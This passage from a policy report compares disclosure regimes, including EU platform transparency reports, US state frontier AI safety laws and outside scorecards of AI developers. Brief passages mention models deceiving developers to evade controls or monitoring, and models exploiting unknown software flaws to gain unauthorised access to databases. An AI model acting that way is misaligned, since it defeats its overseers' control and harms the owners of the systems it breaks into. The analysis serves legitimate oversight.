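A ranking makes the companies at the bottom want to catch up. When INPO ranks nuclear plants, the lowest-ranked company has the least safe plant, so everyone gains if it catches up. Agri Stats sales reports ranked meat producers by price, so the company at the bottom was the cheapest seller, and its customers paid more once it caught up.

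INPO's members don't share sensitive figures on costs and electricity sales, and they have agreed not to use INPO's information for commercial advantage. These limits matter more than they did in 1979, because some members now compete with each other to sell power.

Other industries can't always separate safety information from commercially sensitive information so easily. When the oil spill commission suggested an equivalent of INPO for offshore drilling, it noted that executives would want assurance that joint safety work wouldn't later be used as evidence of an antitrust violation. The head of the government's drilling regulator also warned that inspections by competitors could expose confidential technology. Competitors can learn little about a drilling company's prices from its safety record, but its plans for a new type of well might reveal a lot about its next move. Now that the safe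 harbour is gone, American companies have to judge such cases individually. WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) treats the settlement as a clue to the agencies' expected guidance on cooperation between competitors.

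## Large online platforms in the EU: set templates and compulsory audits

The European Union requires its largest online platforms to publish their results on a set template and pay for an outside audit every year. By contrast, the grades that visiting teams give American nuclear plants are not public. The EU scheme covers a few dozen services, and many of the reported items depend on judgement, such as whether software was right to delete a post.

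### Who reports, and on what

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, governs how online services deal with illegal content and enforce their own rules. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission listed 25 such services in July 2026, five of them owned by Google and three by Meta. On 31 August it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, according to *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* (Erkul Dayanc, 2026). ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it can search the web to answer questions. It has until the end of December to comply.

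The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* sets out what these services must publish:

- every six months, a report on content moderation (removing or restricting posts and accounts), including the number of decisions, the error rate of automated systems and the size of the moderation team
- a record of each moderation decision, for a public database
- every year, an assessment of the risks the service creates, such as harm to minors, and of the measures against them
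- every year, an auditor's report and the platform's response to it

Each service counts its own users, and some of the counts look wrong. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports to use the new template and found that YouTube had reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and about 2 million foreign tourists a month. Google's report suggests that a country's users should not normally outnumber its residents and businesses combined. Google attributes the excess partly to its limited ability to recognise one person on several devices.

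The error makes no practical difference to YouTube, which reports nearly 480 million users across the EU, but it could matter a great deal to a service near the threshold of 45 million. The pornography site Stripchat no longer had to meet the strictest duties after the Commission decided in May 2025 that its audience had fallen below that number.

### What the template changed

The first reports, published in autumn 2023, covered different periods. Facebook's and Instagram's covered 159 days from late April, X's covered 54 days from late August, and TikTok's covered only September. The platforms also used their own file formats and categories. A reader who wanted to know whether TikTok or X removed more hate speech would have had to compare figures based on different periods and definitions.

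*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) replaced these with a single template. Since July 2025, very large platforms have reported on the same half-year periods, using the same machine-readable format and categories of illegal content. They have two months to publish after each period ends, so the first reports came out in February 2026.

The instructions include many detailed counting rules. For example, a moderator who speaks German, French and English counts once under each language but only once in the total, and two complaints about the same video count as two.

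The Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that people could now easily compare how many decisions platforms make about, for example, scams or the protection of minors. But differences in these numbers are hard to interpret. In the second half of 2025, Pinterest filed about two database records per monthly user, TikTok about one, and X about one for every 300 users. Pinterest's higher rate might reflect worse content, stricter rules, better detection or a different way of counting. English water companies' incident counts are similarly hard to interpret.

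The share of all views that went to content that broke the rules would be a more useful figure, because it is the best indicator of what users see. The template requires a measure of this sort, but each platform chooses its own and describes it in a text box of up to 5,000 characters, so it is among the hardest figures to compare across platforms.

### One error rate, calculated two ways

Platforms must report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of the software's decisions that were right. Precision is the share of removed posts that broke the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software removed.

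Suppose two platforms use identical software. Each has a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rules. The software removes 8,000 posts, 400 of them wrongly, so it catches 7,600 of the 10,000. Platform A estimates its figures by having staff check a random sample of all posts. Platform B has its own staff check only posts that the software removed.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.7% | 95% |
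| Precision | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 76% | 100% |

Platform B gets perfect recall because it never looks at the posts its software missed. Platform A's accuracy is high mainly because most posts are harmless, so even software that removed nothing would be 99% accurate.

A third platform might count a removal as an error only if a user appealed and won. If users successfully appealed 200 of the 400 wrong removals, the platform would report an error rate of 2.5% among removed posts, when the true rate is 5%.

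The template allows all of this because it calls for a description of each platform's method but does not prescribe one. In its instructions, the European Commission also asks for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", although nobody can calculate a meaningful recall from removed posts alone.

The platforms seem to have used different methods to calculate their published figures. Facebook reported a recall of 52% and X reported 99%, but X's software is probably not almost twice as good at finding rule-breaking posts. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for advertisements and 0.15% for users' content, probably because it defined recall differently for the two. It also reported 98.9% accuracy for users' content, which would be consistent with the low recall if about 1% of that content broke the rules and the software missed nearly all of it, but this explanation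 is less likely.

Platforms must also break the figures down by the EU's 24 official languages, which matters because software that works well in English may work badly in Maltese. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, X covered seven, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of its content. Country is a poor substitute for language, since a country can have several official languages, as Belgium does with three.

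Appeals are another indication of how often platforms make wrong decisions. Users made 165 million appeals through platforms' internal systems in two years, and 30% succeeded, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. People whose posts clearly broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all decisions. Successful appeals against removals also reveal little about the posts that software missed.

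### Checking the reports against the database

Since September 2023 platforms have had to send the database a record of each moderation decision, including the reason and whether software made it. The same decisions should also appear in the totals in the platforms' reports, so researchers can compare the two. Outsiders have no similar check on the chemical releases that American factories report.

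*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of platforms' database records with their own reports. It covered all 353 million records that eight social media platforms filed in the first 100 days. X filed 466,400 records in those 100 days but reported about 2.05 million actions over 54 days. According to X's report, software took 74% of its actions against accounts, but none of its database records mentioned automation. TikTok reported that software made 45% of removals, but the share in its database records was 95%. The periods covered by TikTok's report and its records only partly overlapped.

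Facebook and Instagram reported removing more than 90% of content automatically, but neither filed any records of fully automated decisions. Meta may have counted these removals as partly automated because its staff check the software's accuracy. The researchers disagreed with that classification, since no person takes part in the decision itself.

The database's design contributed to these problems. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) analysed 131 million records from November 2023 and concluded that the database's structure left platforms too much discretion. The Commission has since introduced the same categories for the database and the reports.

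Trujillo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 630 million records from the second half of 2025, when the eight platforms were using the template. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its own rules, and its two columns should match.

| Platform | Records in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
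| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, without advertisements | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |

In some categories, the database also contained more actions than the platform's report. Snapchat filed 1.76 million records of actions that followed a complaint about illegal content, but its report listed only 2,961. It might have classified the same actions differently in the two places, but that can't fully explain the mismatches, because its database records total only 2.45 million, while its report lists 19.8 million actions.

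X seems to file records only about illegal content, although the law also covers posts that a platform removes for breaking its own rules. It filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period. The records it did file arrived a median of 31 days after the decision. Nearly all of them described decisions that people made without software on the day the content appeared, which the researchers found implausible. X's report was much more detailed and consistent than its records, and the researchers suspect that separate teams prepared the two.

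A mismatch shows that at least one figure is wrong or that the two count different things, but not which figure is closer to the truth. If a platform left some decisions out of both figures, the comparison would miss them. Still, the test takes little work and identifies individual companies, which the digit test on factory reports could not.

Some errors were simple enough for a computer to catch. X reported more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total, and TikTok used the country code for Ireland instead of the language code for Irish. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking reports automatically before publication.

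### What an auditor can add

Outsiders can only find that two figures disagree, but an auditor can look at the platform's own systems to find out why. The Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year and to give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor's opinion on whether the platform met its obligations can be positive, positive with comments or negative. The audit must provide "reasonable" assurance, the stricter level that EU lawmakers decided not to require for sustainability reports.

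According to the European Commission, the platform must publish the audit results within three months of receiving them and state whether and how it is following the auditor's recommendations. Illinois has also adopted an audit requirement, for AI developers.

An audit can't make platforms comparable on an indicator that has no standard definition. An auditor could confirm that Platform B checked its removed posts carefully and calculated recall correctly, but B's 100% recall would still be useless for comparing Platforms A and B. The regulator would have to choose one method first.

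Audits also don't seem to have fixed the mismatches. The eight social media platforms had been under the audit duty since 2023, and Trujillo and colleagues published the first discrepancies that December, but many remained two years later. One remedy would be for auditors to draw a random sample of decisions from a platform's internal system and check whether each one appears in the database and is counted in the report's totals. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) proposed a cross-check of this kind, using internal data as well as the public sources.

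Another weakness is that platforms choose and pay their own auditors, so a firm that is strict about doubtful cases risks losing the client. Auditors of company accounts have the same problem, but they have detailed standards to point to when a client objects. An auditor who thinks a platform has underestimated the risk to children has much less to rely on. A regulator could remove the conflict of interest by appointing the auditors and charging the platforms for them, but the shortage of standards would remain.

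### Fines for weak risk assessments

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. It had issued three fines by late July 2026, and none was for inaccurate figures in a moderation report.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Fine | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor register of advertisements, and limits on researchers' access to data |
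| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | Inadequate risk assessment and weak measures against illegal products |

The fines on the two shopping sites are more relevant to other disclosure schemes, because a risk assessment is the company's own judgement. Temu's assessment relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own site, according to The Paypers' *The European Commission fines Temu EUR 200 mln for DSA violations*. The Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. Many of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys were dangerous. Customs data supported these findings.

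AliExpress relied on one measure that didn't show whether illegal products were on sale, according to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*. It also failed to consider whether it had enough moderators. The template now makes a shortage easier to see, because it asks for the number of moderators and the number of decisions made without automation. A regulator could calculate the number of these decisions per moderator for every platform and question the outliers.

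These cases show that a regulator can disprove a company's judgement if it can test the product itself. The process was slow, taking 19 months for Temu and 28 for AliExpress, and it depended on the harm being easy to sample. Anyone can buy a charger and test it, but it is much harder to find out whether a recommendation system makes teenagers unhappy.

An EU report on the platforms' risks was more favourable about their safeguards as a whole. It identified many risks but rated the measures against them as effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*.

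The Commission has been less open than it requires platforms to be. It did not publish its decision against X, which became public in January 2026 only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Other platforms could have learned from the details in the decision. For example, X's reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application for a verified badge (Fabbri 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

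In *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, Alaphilippe (2026) describes asking the Commission why it had not published the decision. The Commission answered, in part, that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. American nuclear inspectors defend their secrecy in much the same way, but they rely on plant staff to speak freely, whereas the Commission can demand documents.

It will be hard to measure whether the scheme has improved moderation, because very few services are close to the threshold of 45 million users. The British pay gap researchers could compare workers at thousands of firms on either side of 250 staff. The fined companies may provide better evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to study the risks on its own site and use "reliable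 metrics" to check whether its measures work. Repeating the test purchases of chargers and toys would show whether the site had become safer, without relying on Temu's figures.

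## Frontier AI developers: the disclosure laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU

The ten or so companies that train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier AI developers, have no disclosure template, whereas Facebook and TikTok must fill in the same one. Four sets of rules now require frontier developers to disclose how they handle the risk of a catastrophe, but each developer writes its own safety policy, chooses its own tests and decides which results would be alarming.

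### Three similar state laws and a European code

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have regulated the largest models more strictly, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, implements their recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis describes the law as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

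When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced that she had agreed changes with the legislature. The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois adopted a third version on 6 July 2026, which goes further than the other two by requiring a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

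The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. It sets out how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act of 2024, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show that it meets them in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025.

The state columns in the table come from the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the amended New York text from the New York State Senate (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

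| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing power used to train the model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue for full duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | None |
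| Public documents | Safety framework, report on each new model | The same, plus a list of companies that have filed | The same as New York, plus the audit report | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks |
| Confidential filings | Risks from the developer's own use of its models, usually every three months | The same | The same | Full framework and model reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
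| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who checks | Attorney general | New state office, attorney general | Auditor hired by the developer, attorney general | The EU's AI Office |

All three states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

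A developer with a model above 10²⁶ operations but revenue of only $400 million has fewer duties than one above the revenue threshold. It must report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but it doesn't need a safety framework. It also can't be fined for breaking these rules, because the fines apply only to developers above the threshold.

The fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. A company that broke several rules would face several fines, but these would still total far less than the £75 million in penalties that Southern Water avoided.

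### What developers have to publish

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten topics. These include when it would consider a model dangerous, what safeguards it would then apply, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, which the act defines as foreseeable risks that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

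The legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the act's findings. But the only items every developer must report in much the same form are seven facts about each new model: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the model's supported languages, its types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. Anyone can check most of these, but none measures how safe the model is. Large developers must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and how far outside evaluators took part, but each developer chooses its own method and format.

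Suppose two developers want to know whether their models could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Developer A gives a written planning exercise to 50 volunteers, half of whom can use the model, and finds that those with the model score 1.4 times as high as those without. It has set its limit at 2 times. Developer B asks its model 300 multiple-choice questions, and the model gets 70% right, against a limit of 80%. Both report that their model is below their danger threshold, and both have complied with the law. A reader can't tell which model is more dangerous or whether either limit is sensible. Platforms created a similar problem by calculating recall in different ways, but these developers aren't even measuring the same quantity.

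Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for not following its own framework, whereas an Australian employer can truthfully report a harassment policy that nobody follows. Materially false or misleading statements about following the framework are also violations, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The drawback is that a developer has a reason to promise less. Skipping a test could cost a developer $1 million if it wrote that outside experts "will test every new model before release", but it can skip every test without penalty if it wrote only that it "may invite outside experts to test models". Australian employers that choose their own gender equality targets have a similar reason to choose easy ones.

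A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient promise, and then has 30 days to publish the new framework and a justification. It could therefore drop its testing promise on 1 March, release an untested model on 2 March, and publish its reasons on 31 March. New York and Illinois copied this provision.

New York is the most likely of the three states to introduce fixed indicators, because its new office, part of the Department of Financial Services, can write regulations and add reporting requirements without a new law. In May 2026 Andrew Gounardes, the senator who sponsored the amendments, introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, according to its text on the New York State Senate website. The bill went to a committee. Illinois requires developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, but this doesn't make their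 results comparable if they use different measures, such as 1.4 times and 70%.

### What goes to the government in private

Developers often use a model internally for months before releasing it to the public. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this internal use. Summaries are normally due every three months, but a developer can set another reasonable schedule. In New York, the state's office must agree to any other schedule.

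These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. They could be used for a confidential peer benchmark like Australia's, but no state asks its agency to produce one, and the agency would have to compare documents with different contents. None of the four regimes provides for a public ranking, so only private organisations grade AI companies.

The state laws define a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under these rules, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model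 if nobody was hurt.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that.

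The Californian report will be the nearest thing to an official statistic on these companies' safety, but readers can't use it to compare them. A total of three incidents could mean that one developer had all three or that three developers had one each. A total of zero could mean that nothing went wrong, that nothing met the definition of an incident or that somebody didn't report one. Adding detail would make the companies easier to identify because there are so few of them.

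### How much changes without notice

If a law holds a developer only to its own framework, outsiders need to know when the framework changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell them. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks that twelve developers have published since a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, along with whatever each company published about its revisions. Seven of the twelve had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from these seven and traced 710 commitments, including newly added ones.

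A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how strongly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what happens as a result. If a framework says "we will have outside experts test every new model", replacing "will" with "may" or "outside experts" with "our staff" is a material change, but moving the sentence to another chapter is not.

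Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn of the change. In the example, the change is announced if the changelog reads "outside experts will no longer test every model". It is partially announced if the changelog reads "we updated our commitments on outside testing", because readers know where to look but not what happened. It is silent if the changelog doesn't mention the subject.

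Six developers published some account of the changes in eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which 118 (30%) were unannounced and another 134 (34%) only partially announced. Together these make up the 64% in Zhu's main finding, a share that ranged from 48% for one Google DeepMind update to 86% for Microsoft's revision.

These rates exclude revisions at both extremes. Elon Musk's company xAI revised its framework four times without describing what had changed, and counting its 88 changes as unannounced would raise the two rates to 43% and 71%. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, so none of those changes were silent. It did not do this for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0, in which 58 of 86 changes were silent or only partially announced.

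In its account of that revision, Anthropic explained at length why it had given up its commitments to pause development unilaterally, but didn't mention that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". In the next version it referred only to "historical rates", and it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

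Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments (230 of 306) weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. If the 173 new commitments also count as changes, the share falls to just under half. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because both give a promise to halt training the same weight as a promise to publish a summary.

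Zhu's more telling result is that developers were more open about strengthening commitments than weakening them. Where an account of the changes existed, it omitted or only partially announced 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu doesn't claim that developers were hiding anything, since changelog writers may simply be keener to describe additions.

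The main limitation is the coding. Claude, a model made by Anthropic, did the first round, and only Zhu checked it. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and later re-examined 249 rows on which repeat runs had disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 rows. They largely agreed with Zhu on which changes were material, but much less on whether a developer had announced a change fully or partially. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%, so another coder might move the results by a few points. But every coder apart from Zhu was a Claude model applying Zhu's rules, and some of the documents were Anthropic's. Zhu has published the materials, so an independent person could repeat the work.

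The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%. There is no comparable study of safety policies in other industries, such as banking or airlines, so it's unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

Zhu proposes that developers should have to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California requires only a justification. Signatories to the EU code must provide a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, and must send each update to the AI Office within five business days. A sentence such as "we made our safeguard requirements less prescriptive" could satisfy either rule without identifying which requirements had been removed. A list would take a developer little work, because its staff must already know what they changed, and a regulator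 could check it against the old and new texts.

### California's first year

The duty to justify changes doesn't seem to have made revisions more transparent so far. In the three revisions from before 2026 that Zhu studied, 60% of material changes were silent or partially announced, compared with 67% in the five from 2026. Eight revisions are far too few to show that transparency got worse, and one of the five came from Naver, a South Korean company that may not have had California's law in mind.

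xAI's latest revision would be a natural test of the rule. Between its December 2025 and June 2026 versions, it weakened, removed or relocated 24 of 48 commitments, and Zhu found no published account. If xAI is above the revenue threshold, and if a change on this scale is a "material modification", which SB 53 doesn't define, the company owed the public a justification within 30 days. Zhu doesn't accuse it of a breach, and only the attorney general can bring a case.

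Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework whose wording closely follows the act's. In it, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications, which is more than the act requires. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them. Anthropic's duty to follow its own framework presumably applies to the compliance framework, in which case it could break a promise made only in its better-known policy without risking a fine.

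The fullest assessment of the act is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer. It reports that risks that were hypothetical when the act passed are now documented. For example, models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Most such break-ins would probably not count as critical safety incidents, because nobody died or got hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The report recommends that California ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without a wider definition of a critical safety incident, the first yearly report under the act could omit the events that legislators most want to know about.

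The report's writers are well informed but not entirely independent. Since they finished their work, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

Outsiders don't know how many incident reports and internal risk assessments the state has received, because the filings are confidential. California's other main source of information is the developers' own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on these safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the act, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of their reports, without names. Staff reports could matter more than the written frameworks, since Southern Water's emails showed what the company had hidden in its figures. Illinois has similar protections,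 but New York's amended act has none.

### Whether flexible disclosure is enough

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a way out of what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government acting now may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The act lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and lawmakers can use that evidence to write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues call the act a first step and want California to build up organisations that can test models independently.

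The EU's platform rules give this argument some support, because the Commission wrote its common template after the first reports proved impossible to compare. If a regulator had set a fixed indicator for dangerous AI capabilities in 2023, it would probably have picked a test that today's models pass easily, and companies would still be reporting their results on it.

But SB 53 sets out no process for moving from flexible reports to comparable ones. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions of covered models and companies every year, but it has no duty to recommend which results all companies should report. The act also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or demand the test data behind a summary. "Trust but verify" therefore describes the Carnegie proposal better than it describes the current act.

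According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the state's bill required independent audits from 2030 and covered developers with revenue above $100 million, but its supporters dropped the audits and raised the threshold to $500 million to reduce opposition. After the 2024 veto, a weaker law may have been the only kind that could pass.

From January 2028, every large developer in Illinois must hire an outside auditor once a year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving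 the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An audit of this kind could catch a developer that skipped a promised test, which outsiders have almost no chance of discovering. The three states' frameworks cover the same ten topics, so most developers will probably use one document for all of them. An auditor's published finding in Illinois could then give the attorneys general of California and New York a reason to investigate.

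However, the audit covers compliance with the act, which doesn't set a required level of safety for models. As with the platforms' recall figures, the auditor could confirm Developer B's 70% but not that 80% was a reasonable limit. Zhu also points out that an auditor who reads only the current framework will treat every earlier weakening as normal.

The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but frontier AI safety, like platforms' risk assessments, has none as settled as those for company accounts. This is the best argument for waiting, because an early audit could make a weak framework look officially approved. But auditors are unlikely to develop settled standards without doing audits. Illinois has given them about 18 months to prepare. Its developers, like the EU's platforms, will choose and pay the firm that audits them.

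### Federal law and pre-emption

In December 2025, about a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order that tried to take control of AI regulation from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, since that generally takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and the states have kept legislating. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed his state's act in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass something similar, the Daily Herald reported.

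The California, New York and Illinois acts have the same thresholds and the same definition of an incident, and they require frameworks on the same topics. A developer that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor will have met most of what all three require. Companies often object that state laws create a patchwork, and Levi and colleagues use the word too. It fits AI laws in general, but it fits these three acts less well. The patchwork would become a real burden if New York used its rulemaking power to prescribe one set of indicators and another state prescribed a different one.

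The state acts leave room for a federal system. California and New York can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if it is at least as strict, although developers must still send New York copies of the reports. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. A federal scheme without audits would therefore replace California's incident rules more easily than Illinois's, unless Congress expressly overrode the states. By its own terms, California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a weak federal law could leave the public with less information than it has now.

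## Scorecards for AI companies by outside researchers

Disclosure rules in the United States and the EU leave public comparison of frontier AI developers to private organisations, two of which publish regular scorecards. Academics from Stanford and other American universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts the facts companies disclose about their general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, runs the AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades for how responsibly they develop AI. Each scorecard covers about ten companies, which have no legal duty to respond.

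### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The transparency index gives a company one point for each item it discloses from a list of 100. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 points are for what went into the model, such as training data and computing power, 30 are for the model itself, including tests for risks, and 36 are for what happens after release. For example, a company gets one point for stating how much computing power the final training run used, and another for publishing its whistleblower policy.

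In spring 2025 the researchers asked 23 companies to write reports answering the 100 questions, and seven did. The researchers wrote the reports for six others that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and also had an AI agent search for information. On average, the agent found information they had missed on 13 questions per company, and missed information they had found on 8. If a team of specialists can overlook that much published material, most customers have little chance of finding it.

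Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Every company then had a week to respond to its draft score. Scores rose by almost 10 points on average afterwards, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. Only 7 points separate fourth place from sixth in the final table, so the order in the middle depends partly on how hard each company argued.

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Companies that agree to write a report may simply be more open, so the researchers compared the two groups on six items that anyone can check, such as whether the model's weights are available to download. The report writers averaged 4.6 of these and the others 3.5, a much smaller difference than in the full scores. Six items are too few to be conclusive, but much of the gap in the full scores probably reflects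 the effort of filling in the report. The extra points are still deserved, because the index publishes the reports and they give the public new information.

A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can still get the point for energy use by saying so and naming the cloud provider that does know. All points count equally, so an organisation chart is worth as much as the results of a risk test. On the ten questions about risks and the safeguards built into the model, IBM scored 9, Anthropic and OpenAI 7 each, AI21 Labs 6, and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, 4. Overall, though, Writer scored 72 and AI21 Labs 66, far ahead of Anthropic on 46 and OpenAI on 35.

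### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers gathered all the information themselves, but in 2024 they began asking companies for reports. In those reports, the average company made new information public on about 17 questions.

The table shows the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give lower 2025 scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) than the table does, but only the table's scores are consistent with their overall average of 40.69.

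| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Average of these nine | – | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

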